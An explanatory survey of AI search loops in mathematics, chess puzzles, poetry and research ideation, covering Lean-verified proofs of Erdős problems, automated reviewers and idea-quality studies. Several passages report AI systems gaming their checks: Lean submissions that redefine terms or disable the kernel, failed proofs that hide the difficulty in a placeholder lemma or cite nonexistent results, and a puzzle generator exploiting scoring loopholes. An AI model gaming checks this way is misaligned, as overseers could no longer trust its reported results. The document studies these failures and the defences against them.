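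Lin and colleagues studied which choices in a search matter, using 49 tasks from biology and materials science. Each task was to find an equation that fits a set of measurements. A search limited to 128 proposals can make them all in one round, one in each of 128 rounds, or something in between, such as 16 in each of 8 rounds. The number of proposals per round had the largest effect on the result. The best number was between the extremes and generally grew with the total number of proposals. A search with more proposals per round also finishes sooner, since the proposals in a round can run in parallel.

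How the search chose which proposals to build on mattered less. One version kept only the current best, and the other drew from the whole history, favoring high scores. Most comparisons of evolutionary systems concern this choice. But the search had only 128 proposals, compared with TTT-Discover's 25,600, and an archive may matter more in a long search because it lets several lines of work continue.

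*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) tested a much more elaborate procedure, which makes a model follow the steps of the scientific method. The model states a hypothesis, predicts a score, writes the program, tests it and explains any difference from the prediction. When progress stops, a second agent proposes a new way to look at the problem. The task was to find the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. Across 132 proteins, the resulting program, DALE, ranked a real binding site above a decoy 84.2% of the time on average, compared with 80.3% for the standard tool STREME. DALE also ran 11 times as fast as STREME.

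Smith then removed parts of the procedure to see which had produced this success. Each of ten versions of the loop ran ten times, for 15 rounds per run, and the results were compared with the best of 15 independent attempts by the same model. Seven of the ten versions failed to beat the independent attempts. The full procedure averaged 0.803, compared with 0.846 for independent sampling, and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The model also predicted its scores poorly, with the actual score falling within the predicted range only 32% to 61% of the time, depending on the version.

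The simplest loop scored highest by a clear margin, at 0.891. Its prompt contained the problem, the test's interface, a baseline program and the last attempt. So feedback from one attempt to the next helped, but the extra steps made the results worse.

This lead disappeared on held-out data from 53 proteins. The best program from the bare loop scored 0.874, the best independent attempt 0.876 and the best program from the full procedure 0.877. The test used during the search was probably the weak point. In one run, the held-out score rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699 while the search score kept improving.

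Smith concludes that such agents only sample and recombine what training put into the model. Evidence from one model and one task is too narrow to support that. The equal scores on held-out data also make independent sampling look better than it was. Its best program on that data had only a middling score, 0.802, on the test used during the search, so someone choosing by that test would have discarded it.

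### The model and the budget

*OptiArena* (Peng and Wang, 2026) kept the search procedure fixed and varied the model. Twelve models each received a weak program for playing a game and could edit it five times, with feedback after each edit. The games were Connect 4, Othello, Hex, Breakthrough and 2048. Average scores ranged from 0.31 for Mistral Small to 0.67 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The exact ranking means little, because each model had only one run per game and the average mixes different measures, such as the share of optimal moves for Connect 4 and agreement with a strong program for Othello. Still, the wide range suggests that the choice of model matters a good deal.

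Improving a competent program was much harder than improving a weak one. In 47 of the 60 cases that began with a competent program, the best candidate was the starting program itself, and only 8 cases improved on it. Making more than 5 edits didn't help with the weak programs either. On the three games with a stable measure, the median score was 0.74 after 5 edits and 0.72 after 10 or 15.

Liu and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between the effects of using a larger model and of training it. On the flattest-top problem, replacing Qwen3-8B with the much larger gpt-oss-120b raised the result from 0.9448 to 0.9537 with fixed weights. Training the larger model then added a smaller gain, to 0.9591. On the lowest-peak problem, the larger model was slightly worse than the smaller one until training improved it. So whether the model or the training contributes more can differ even between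 closely related problems.

Spending more brings diminishing returns once a search approaches its ceiling. In Sander's packing run, the first five rounds cost $4.96 and raised the total by 0.57, while the last nine cost $22.76 and raised it by 0.02. Sander calculates that a rule to stop when progress slows would have halved the cost and lowered the final total by 0.006.

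## Proof checkers as acceptance tests

AlphaEvolve and similar systems search for an object or a program whose quality a computer can measure. Most open problems in mathematics instead require a proof that something is true in every case, which no list of examples can provide. A generate-and-test loop can still work on these problems if the model writes its proofs in a formal language and a proof checker is the acceptance test. AI researchers usually use Lean, a programming language for mathematics with a large library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib.

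### What Lean checks

A theorem in Lean is a line of code that states a claim, and its proof is a series of commands called tactics. Lean runs the tactics in order and keeps a list of goals, the claims that still need a proof. When the list is empty, a small core program called the kernel checks the finished proof, so a faulty tactic can't get a wrong proof accepted.

Take the claim that 0 + n = n for every natural number n. Lean defines addition by two rules: n + 0 is n, and n + (k + 1) is (n + k) + 1. So n + 0 = n is true by definition, but 0 + n = n needs a proof. A model might start with this:

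```
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  rfl
```

The tactic `rfl` proves an equation whose two sides are equal by definition. Here it fails, and the error message points out that `0 + n` and `n` are not equal by definition. Both rules depend on whether the second number is 0 or larger, and n could be either. That suggests treating the two cases separately:

```
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
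  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => sorry
```

The case n = 0 now works. In the other case, Lean supplies the assumption `ih`, which is that 0 + k = k, and the goal is 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1. The word `sorry` is a placeholder that closes a goal without proving it. Lean allows it with a warning, so a model can find out whether its plan holds together before it fills in the details. Replacing `sorry` with `rw [← Nat.add_assoc, ih]` completes the proof. It regroups 0 + (k + 1) as (0 + k) + 1 and then uses the assumption to turn 0 + k into k. (An automatic tactic called `omega` would have proved the whole theorem in one step.)

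Harder theorems are proved the same way. Someone states the theorem formally, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The model proposes a proof, reads Lean's errors and repairs it. If a step is too big, the model splits it into lemmas, which are smaller theorems with their own proofs. Lean's result for the whole proof is only pass or fail, which would normally leave a search without guidance. The error messages and finished lemmas provide much of that guidance, because they show which part failed and let the model keep the parts that work.

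A Lean file can run without errors and still not prove the intended theorem. It could redefine a term so that the theorem becomes trivial, add the conclusion as an axiom, or use a setting to switch off the kernel's check. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) guard against this in *FrontierMath Erdős* with Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator runs the submission in isolation and compares its theorem and definitions with a trusted copy. It permits only Lean's three standard axioms and rechecks the entire proof with the kernel. The result still depends on the kernel, Comparator and the isolation working correctly.

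### What Lean cannot check

Lean accepts a proof of 0 + n = n just as it would accept a solution to a famous problem. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solvers to Research* that a checked proof doesn't show that the theorem is important or new, or that the formal statement means what its author intended.

The last gap causes the most trouble in practice. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes running AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that searches for Lean proofs, on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Some of these problems use the word "density" without saying which kind. For example, the share of whole numbers up to N that begin with the digit 1 is 11% at N = 99, 56% at N = 199 and 11% again at N = 999. The numbers that begin with 1 have an upper density of about 56% and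 a lower density of about 11%, but no natural density, because that requires the share to approach a single value as N grows.

Part of Erdős problem 741 is whether one can always divide a set of whole numbers whose pairwise sums have positive density into two parts so that the sums within each part also have positive density. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, AlphaProof Nexus showed that the answer is no for natural density and yes for upper density, while the question for lower density is still open. Lean accepted both proofs, and both are correct. The wording of the problem changed to "upper density" only after the system had found its answer for natural density.

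Even if few problems are misstated, they can account for most of the accepted proofs, because a mistake in a hard problem often makes it easy. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 formal conjectures contain a mistake, that half of these become easy enough for the model to prove, and that the model can prove 2% of the correct ones. It will then prove 25 misstated conjectures and 19 correct ones.

Tsoukalas and colleagues had Gemini translate 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) into Lean. Before attempting a conjecture, the system had to prove that the formal definition gives the right first few terms of the sequence. This check catches a mistranslated definition but not a mistranslated claim about the sequence, so people also reviewed the statements of the conjectures the system proved. They counted 44 as correctly stated and previously unproven.

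### How AlphaProof Nexus searches

In the basic version of AlphaProof Nexus, several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro work on a theorem independently. Each edits a Lean file, runs Lean after every turn and uses the errors to guide its next edit. If the file still contains a `sorry` when a session ends, the model adds a comment about what it has learned, and the next session starts from that file.

The full version adds two tools. One is AlphaProof, an earlier Google DeepMind program for proving theorems in Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how AlphaProof's network suggests promising tactics while a tree search explores where they lead. AlphaProof tries to fill a gap in the file and returns a proof, a disproof, or a failure message.

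The other tool is an evolutionary search over unfinished proofs. Lean returns the same result for all of them, so a cheaper model compares them for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the system turns these comparisons into ratings like those used in chess. The system uses the ratings to choose which earlier attempts to include in the next prompt, but a proof is still accepted only if it passes Lean's check.

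The system's work on Erdős problem 125 shows how its parts work together. Set A contains the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on), and set B is defined the same way in base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on). The question, open since 1996, is whether the sums of one number from each set have positive lower density. The model guessed that they don't and wrote a proof plan with four lemmas. AlphaProof proved three of them in ten minutes, but not the one that contained the real difficulty.

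The model then split that lemma into separate claims, including that some powers of 3 and 4 are almost equal in relative terms and that the sums leave gaps near such powers. For example, 3⁵ is 243 and 4⁴ is 256. The largest member of A below 243 is 121 and the largest member of B below 256 is 85, so there are no sums from 207 to 242. The full proof repeatedly thins out the sums in this way at larger scales. After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved the rest in under three minutes.

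Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full version on all 353 formal statements of Erdős problems available at the time, with a limit of 3,000 sessions per statement. It proved 9 of them, or 2.5%. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the nine statements belong to seven problems, and that it unambiguously resolved only four of those problems.

The computing cost was a few hundred dollars per solved problem, but this leaves out the 344 failures. If each failure cost as little as $200, the total would be nearly $8,000 for each of the nine solved problems.

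In a sample of the failures, the highest-rated attempts often moved the whole difficulty into one lemma marked `sorry`, which restated the theorem in slightly different words. Instructions not to do this didn't help. Other attempts relied on "established results" that did not exist. The rating model evidently gave such proofs high scores, which is a good reason to accept a proof only if Lean verifies it.

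The basic version later solved all nine problems too. On six of them, the full version cost two to five times less for two hard problems and about twice as much for the other four. AlphaProof alone solved none, and neither did the basic version with smaller models. So a simple loop with a strong model did well here, as it did in many of the searches for mathematical objects. But the comparison covers only problems that the full version had already solved, so it can't show whether the basic version would have solved others.

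A different prover, described in *h1* (2026), succeeded in 69% of single attempts on the same six problems, compared with 72% for the full version of AlphaProof Nexus. It failed every attempt at problem 125 because Lean ran out of time.

### Aristotle and Erdős problem 728

Erdős problem 728 is about how large the gap a + b − n can be if a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. For example, if n = 4, a = 3 and b = 2, the gap is 1, and 12 divides 24. Without further restrictions the question is trivial, because if a = n, the gap is b and both products are n! × b!, so the gap can be any size.

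*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes a formal proof that settled only one reading of a problem, which was stated vaguely on the Erdős problems website. Kevin Barreto announced the proof on January 4, 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had written an argument in ordinary mathematical language, and Aristotle, a Lean system from the company Harmonic, had worked from it to produce the formal proof. Participants in the website's forum agreed to count the proof as a partial result and worked out which version of the problem Erdős had probably meant.

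Barreto then asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version. It could, and Aristotle finished a new Lean proof on January 6. The proof shows that the gap can grow in proportion to the logarithm of n even when a and b both stay well below n. Lean had also accepted the first proof, and people had to notice that the proof answered a different question.

One success is little evidence of how often the combination works. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that Aristotle failed to formalise either of two research papers on other Erdős problems after tens of hours.

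### Success rates on a fixed set of problems

Announcements of solved problems rarely include the number of failed attempts. *FrontierMath Erdős* counts failures by testing every model on the same 68 conjectures with the same budget. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, chose the conjectures as the most difficult and interesting ones still open in August 2026. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours, and could run Lean without limit.

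A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247. The other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. At $300 per attempt and a success rate of 3%, a solution costs about $10,000 on average.

The researchers also made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, with varying settings and often larger budgets. Over all attempts it solved five conjectures:

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
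|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures all failed. The chance of success per attempt evidently varies enormously between problems, and when it does, coverage grows slowly. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved conjecture.

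Erdős Problem 1 dates from 1931 and was probably the oldest of his problems still open. It concerns sets such as {3, 5, 6, 7}, in which every selection of numbers has a different sum. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that, for any fixed fraction, the largest number can be smaller than that fraction of 2ⁿ when n is large enough.

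Easier conjectures give much higher rates. *OEIS Open* (2026) ran general-purpose models on the 492 OEIS conjectures, with a limit of $50 each. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30%, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%, compared with 9% for AlphaProof Nexus at a similar cost. Part of the gap may come from how results were counted, since the 9% includes only conjectures that passed a manual review. But if most of the gap is real, newer models have made more difference than the specialised search did.

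### Proofs that went into Lean afterwards

In all these experiments except Barreto's, the model could consult Lean while it was still looking for a proof. Several of the most prominent results of 2026 came about differently. On August 1, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten well-known problems. According to the announcement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people then wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model put each argument into Lean only after that. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of the proofs but credits the model with the arguments. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean files contain no `sorry`.

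The cost is less clear. According to the passage Mowshowitz quotes, finding the solutions "to these problems" took about $2,000 worth of tokens, which sounds like a total, but Willison (2026) understood it as less than $2,000 for each problem. He also notes that OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had spent that much on without success. Noam Brown of OpenAI confirmed that some attempts failed, including some at other major problems.

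The mathematician Levent Alpöge gave the same ten problems to Claude Fable, which had no internet access, and had solutions to five within a day. This suggests that part of OpenAI's achievement was thinking to give these problems to a model.

The October release was much larger, with 722 manuscripts containing solutions to or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them all to an internal frontier model. The model had received about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. By OpenAI's estimate, each result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use, according to Chen's *OpenAI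 Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026).

About 45% of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released came with Lean code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Nearly 400 had none, and OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors. It withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on.

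Lean rejects a proof that depends on a wrong sign, so a complete formal version would have exposed the mistake. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it includes only the errors that somebody found within a day.

Later in October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. According to *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026), the proof was complete on October 18, the Lean version followed a day later, and the company published both on October 26.

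Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on November 23. The theorem concerns the permanent of a matrix, which resembles the determinant but has only plus signs. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are fast ways to compute the determinant of a large matrix. One of the August results was that a formula for the permanent of an n × n matrix needs at least on the order of n⁴/log n operations. VP ≠ VNP is much stronger, since it means that no fixed power of n is enough, even if the computation can reuse intermediate results.

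Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP have Lean versions. These show that the theorem is true, but not whether Lean helped to find either proof, because a Lean file doesn't record how its author found the argument.

### Testing during the search and testing after it

In AlphaProof Nexus, the model uses Lean's errors to decide what to write next, and it reaches the final proof by repeating this loop. The proof of local smoothing, however, was complete before its Lean version existed. Lean made that result more certain, but the proof is weak evidence that outside testing helps a model find proofs, and better evidence of what a strong model can do in one long run.

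Such cases still involve some generating and testing. Giving 4,000 problems to a model and publishing results on 372 of them is a search across problems, mostly with one try at each. A model may also try and drop many approaches during a single run, using its own judgment as the test. In a run described as "one prompt to one agent", the agent may have used Lean or other programs hundreds of times, or it may have only written prose.

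Testing can also take place during training. AlphaProof learned by reinforcement learning on a large number of problems that an automatic system had translated into Lean, so a proof checker helped train the program. Less is known about how OpenAI's models were trained. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* reports that the company's 2025 mathematical olympiad team relied on general reinforcement learning and long reasoning instead of specialised mathematical tools. This doesn't show which problems the 2026 models trained on, or how much of that training used proof checkers.

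A mistake early in a long argument can invalidate everything after it, and using Lean during the search catches such a mistake at once. But a model that has to write Lean from the start is limited to what it can formalise. Some standard results are missing from Mathlib, and proving them can take more work than the new argument. Tsoukalas and colleagues say that their successes are concentrated in fields where Mathlib is mature.

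Aletheia, another Google DeepMind system, found a proof for Erdős problem 1051 in ordinary mathematical language. *LeanMarathon* describes an 8,513-line Lean version of the paper that grew out of that proof. A model that can first find the argument in prose avoids writing thousands of lines of Lean for an idea that fails.

To measure how much Lean contributes to finding proofs, one would run the same model on the same open problems with the same budget, once with Lean throughout and once with Lean only at the end. Tsoukalas and colleagues compared four versions of their system, but all four used Lean throughout.

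## Applying the loop to writing, puzzles and research ideas

Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it, but no program can compute whether a poem is good or whether a research idea is worth three months of work. To run the loop on these, people have to score them by a measurable substitute for quality, and the search then improves the substitute. A chess engine can check that a puzzle has one solution and estimate how surprising it is. A program can check little about a poem beyond its form. The only quick test of a research idea is often another language model's opinion.

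### Chess puzzles

In a chess puzzle, the solver has to find the winning move in a given position. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (Feng, Veeriah and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that generates positions and accepts those whose solution is unique and counter-intuitive.

The uniqueness test uses the chess program Stockfish, which estimates the winning chances after each move on a scale from −1 to 1. The best move must beat the second best by at least 0.5. Selkee, Rissanen and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models*, give the conversion. An advantage of x hundredths of a pawn counts as

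2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368x)) − 1

A three-pawn advantage scores 0.50, so a move that gains three pawns just passes if every other move leaves the game even. A move worth ten pawns (0.95) fails if another move is worth three, because the puzzle then has two winning answers.

The test for surprise measures how deep Stockfish has to search before it finds the solution. The score is 0.8 × depth/50 − 0.1 × captured/9, where "captured" is the value of any piece the move takes (a queen is 9), and the score must exceed 0.1. A move that takes nothing passes if Stockfish needs a depth of at least 7, while a move that takes a queen needs at least 13. The formula presumably penalizes captures because people look at them first.

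Feng and colleagues chose the weights in this formula using 39 positions that people found counter-intuitive and 45 that they didn't. On 41 other positions, the formula's average precision was 0.74. Ranking every counter-intuitive position above all the rest would score 1, and a random order would score about 0.5. The formula would probably score a little lower on new positions, because the researchers also used these 41 to choose between versions of it.

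A small model trained on puzzles from the website Lichess produced positions that passed both tests 0.22% of the time. Reinforcement learning with the tests as the reward raised this to 2.5%, slightly above the 2.1% pass rate of the Lichess puzzles themselves.

During training, the model also learned to exploit loopholes in the scoring. At first it kept generating the same high-scoring puzzle. It also added extra pieces, such as a third black knight, and set up positions in which the defender could give pointless checks, which made the engine search longer without improving the puzzle. The researchers reduced these problems by rejecting positions that were too similar to earlier ones or had more pieces of a kind than a game starts with.

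Eight strong players then rated ten puzzles from each of four sources on a scale from 0 to 3:

| Source | Creative | Fun | Counter-intuitive | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lichess | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Generated, chosen by the program | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.28 |
| Chess books | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 | 2.74 |
| Generated, chosen by people | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 | 2.59 |

All 40 puzzles had passed the uniqueness and surprise tests, yet their creativity ratings ranged from 1.70 to 2.48 depending on the source, so the tests miss much of what players value. The generated puzzles matched the books only after people had chosen among them. Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating In Silico Creativity* that they generated about 4 million positions, used programs to rank them and sort them by theme, and looked through the top 50 for each theme by hand. The programs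 did nearly all the rejecting, but the final selection by people seems to have mattered a lot.

Three well-known chess authors reviewed the resulting booklet. They were generally positive, but found some positions trivial or unrealistic and thought the booklet lacked the depth of traditional endgame studies. Grandmaster Jonathan Levitt called the endgame compositions "not yet at a prize-winning level". The three rarely agreed on the best puzzles, but all admired one that begins with a rook check, leaving both white rooks open to capture. After Black takes one, White's queen retreats to the far corner of the board, and the attack cannot be stopped.

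Selkee and colleagues built a model that generates chess puzzles on a requested theme, such as an endgame with a fork. One version of their reinforcement learning raised the share of positions with a unique solution and the right theme from 22% to 42%, but lowered the share that were both unique and counter-intuitive from 0.41% to 0.23%. Another version raised the counter-intuitive share to 0.85% but lowered the on-theme share to 16%. Even with a good chess engine, it was hard to simultaneously improve everything a puzzle needs.

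### Verse and wordplay

A program can check an anagram exactly by counting letters, but the count doesn't show whether the anagram is funny. "Dirty room" and "dirty moor" are both anagrams of "dormitory", but only "dirty room" works as a joke.

Verse has the same problem. A program can count a sonnet's lines, look up its rhymes in a pronouncing dictionary and check most of its metre. For a haiku in the English style, it counts five, seven and five syllables, and would accept this:

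> The cat is a cat.
> The cat is also a cat.
> It is still a cat.

A rule against repeated words would exclude this poem, but a loop could produce thousands of equally empty poems that obey the new rule. Form checks are still useful for rejecting broken candidates, just as a compiler rejects invalid programs. But once the form is right, they can't guide the search toward better candidates.

Asking readers doesn't settle the matter either, because their judgments can depend on their expertise. Feng and colleagues cite evidence that AI poems can seem indistinguishable from human ones, but also that experts find them lacking in complex structure. A test that relies on ordinary readers would therefore accept poems that experts would reject.

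People are too slow to judge thousands of poems, so researchers have tried using language models as judges. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), Bradley, Dai and colleagues had a language model write variations on stories and poems, rate their quality and sort them by features such as genre and tone into a MAP-Elites grid. The model's ratings decided which text was kept in each cell. Since model judges tend to prefer text they can easily predict, this could favour conventional poems in every genre. The approach has since been used for images. In Picbreeder, people evolve images by selecting the ones they like, and Selkee and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment that replaced those people with vision-language models.

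### Research ideas on paper

The best evidence on how people judge a model's research ideas comes from Si, Yang and Hashimoto's *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They paid 49 researchers in natural language processing $300 each to write up one idea for a new way of prompting language models, on one of seven topics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 4,000 short ideas on each topic, of which only about 200 were distinct. The model expanded these into full proposals, compared them in pairs over five rounds and submitted the top-ranked ones. A language model then rewrote all the human and model proposals in a uniform style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

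On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a difference that held up in all three statistical tests. The AI ideas also scored higher for excitement (5.19 against 4.55), but that difference did not hold up in every test. They scored slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61) and about the same overall.

The humans probably did not submit their best ideas. Of the 49, 37 came up with their idea just for the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers also often disagreed. When the researchers split them in half and compared which ideas each half put at the top and bottom, the halves agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A reviewer's overall score barely correlated with how feasible the reviewer thought the idea was.

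The loop needs an automatic judge, and the results for judging were worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the accepted paper from a pair of conference submissions 71% of the time. On the ideas in this study, the same method matched the experts' ranking only 53% of the time. When one of the researchers chose the best AI proposals by hand, only 17 of the 49 choices matched the program's, and the hand-picked set scored higher on every measure.

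### Research ideas carried out

In the follow-up, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first study, 24 from the AI and 19 from people. The team assigned the ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and a short paper, and could change experimental details but not the method itself. Then 58 reviewers judged the results blind:

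| | Human, before | Human, after | AI, before | AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure and ended up below the human ideas, but with only 43 projects these final differences could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger that the AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores, since that difference was statistically significant on all four measures.

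Part of the fall may still be luck. In the first study, AI ideas averaged about 5.5 for expected effectiveness, but the 24 that people later carried out averaged 6.0, so some of them probably had generous reviewers. Even if that whole difference of about 0.5 points was luck, a drop of about 1.4 points would remain.

The reviewers' comments suggest an explanation. Reviewers who read a proposal tend to assume that the method will work, and some wrote that their score depended on it. Reviewers who read the finished paper can see that the method hardly beat a basic prompt, or that it was compared only with weak alternatives. Some AI proposals also called for more work than three months allowed. One called for native speakers of many languages to rate the outputs, which reviewers found exciting. The person who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a reviewer complained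 about the lack of human ratings. Six AI projects and no human ones had a change like this, but leaving them out doesn't alter the conclusions.

If the experiment is the real test of an idea, it makes sense to include it in the loop. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that turns each idea into code, runs it on graphics chips and returns a score. One task was to improve a method for training a small model to solve maths problems. In ten rounds, the search raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, just above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. The best result came from dropping two parts of the standard training method and carefully tuning the settings. The other task was to train a small language model quickly. The search cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best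 human entry in a public competition took 2.1 minutes.

So the loop can work on research ideas whose merit a machine can measure as a single number in a reasonable time. Most of the ideas in the earlier studies also promised a measurable gain on some benchmark, but each needed its own data, comparisons and analysis, which took a person about 100 hours.

### Old ideas in new words

Novelty scores can also be too high because a reviewer may not know the paper an idea comes from. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to assume that 50 AI-generated research documents were copied and to look for the sources. The documents were 36 new proposals made with the 2024 system, 4 example proposals that Si and colleagues had published, and 10 AI-written papers that another team had presented as examples of its work.

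For 12 of the 50 proposals (24%), the experts found earlier work that matched all or a significant part of the method, and the earlier researchers agreed. The share is 36% if cases where those researchers couldn't be reached are included. One of the published examples, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", matched an existing paper step by step but used the term "resonance graph" for the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix". The reviewers in the 2024 study had not noticed the match.

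All 50 documents came from AI systems, so the study doesn't show how many human proposals would pass the same check. Experts who expect copying may also overestimate it. In four cases, the people who wrote the supposed source lowered the score by two or more points on the five-point scale, and the figures reflect this.

The 2024 system had a filter for this problem that searched a database of papers, picked the ten most similar and had a language model compare each with the proposal. It removed only about 1% of proposals. To test such filters, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the ideas of 480 real papers as new proposals. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the filter caught 51%. When they gave the model the original paper alongside the disguised version, it caught 89%, so the harder part is finding the right paper. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 proposals they gave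 it.

### The comparison in 2026

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, compare most ideas with what researchers went on to do instead of rating them. They gave six language models the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and looked for matches among the papers published in 2026. A language model compared their problems, motivations, approaches and research plans. The proposals matched the papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. The proposals often shared a problem with a real paper but rarely its approach, and groups of proposals up to 17 times larger didn't come close to closing the gap.

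To check whether proposals that match no paper are good ideas everyone has missed, the team had experts compare proposals and papers blind. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success, and those without a match in the human literature did worst. This is nearly the opposite of the 2024 result, but the two studies made different comparisons. The human ideas now came from papers whose authors had chosen the idea and carried it out, while in 2024 they were mostly thought up for the study. The models also included small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the strongest models of 2026 might do better.

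### The AI Scientist's automated reviewer

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name from Sakana AI that runs the whole research process in a loop. A language model proposes ideas, drops those too similar to work found in a literature search, writes and runs the code, and writes a paper. Each paper costs less than $15 to produce. An automated reviewer, which serves as the loop's test, then scores the paper and accepts or rejects it. The papers and their reviews can go into an archive that the model draws on for its next round of ideas.

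The developers tested it against a machine learning conference's real decisions. For comparison, they used an experiment in which two human committees judged the same submissions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good papers accepted and the share of bad papers rejected, so guessing gives 50%.

| Reviewer | Rejected papers it accepts | Accepted papers it rejects | Balanced accuracy |
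|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee | 17% | 52% | 66% |
| 2024 version | 31% | 39% | 65% |
| 2026 version, papers up to 2024 | 45% | 17% | 69% |
| 2026 version, papers from 2025 | 52% | 17% | 66% |

In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) conclude from the last two rows that the reviewer performs on par with people. Its balanced accuracy is on par, but a loop that produces mostly weak papers needs a test that rarely accepts bad ones, and the newer version accepts them three times as often as the human committee does. If 5% of a system's papers deserved acceptance, the formula for false acceptance implies that only about 8% of the papers this reviewer accepts would deserve it. With the human committee, it would be 13%, which is also low.

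The strictness of such a reviewer also depends heavily on the model and the settings. In the 2024 tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 95% of the papers that the conference had rejected, while GPT-4o-mini accepted only 1% of them but rejected 94% of the papers that the conference had accepted. In an outside test, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), the reviewer rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four that people had accepted, and accepted one that people had rejected. Ten papers is a small sample, but the reviewer's decisions don't seem to match people's. On the proposals in the 2024 idea study, the same reviewer agreed with the experts 43% of the time, which is no better than guessing, though its designers had built it for finished papers.

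Yamada and colleagues also report that the automated reviewer gave higher scores to papers produced with newer models and with more computing per paper. To get human verdicts, the team submitted three papers to a conference workshop, whose reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI but not which. One paper scored 6.33, high enough for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, and people had selected the system's most promising outputs at every stage. The team judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference.

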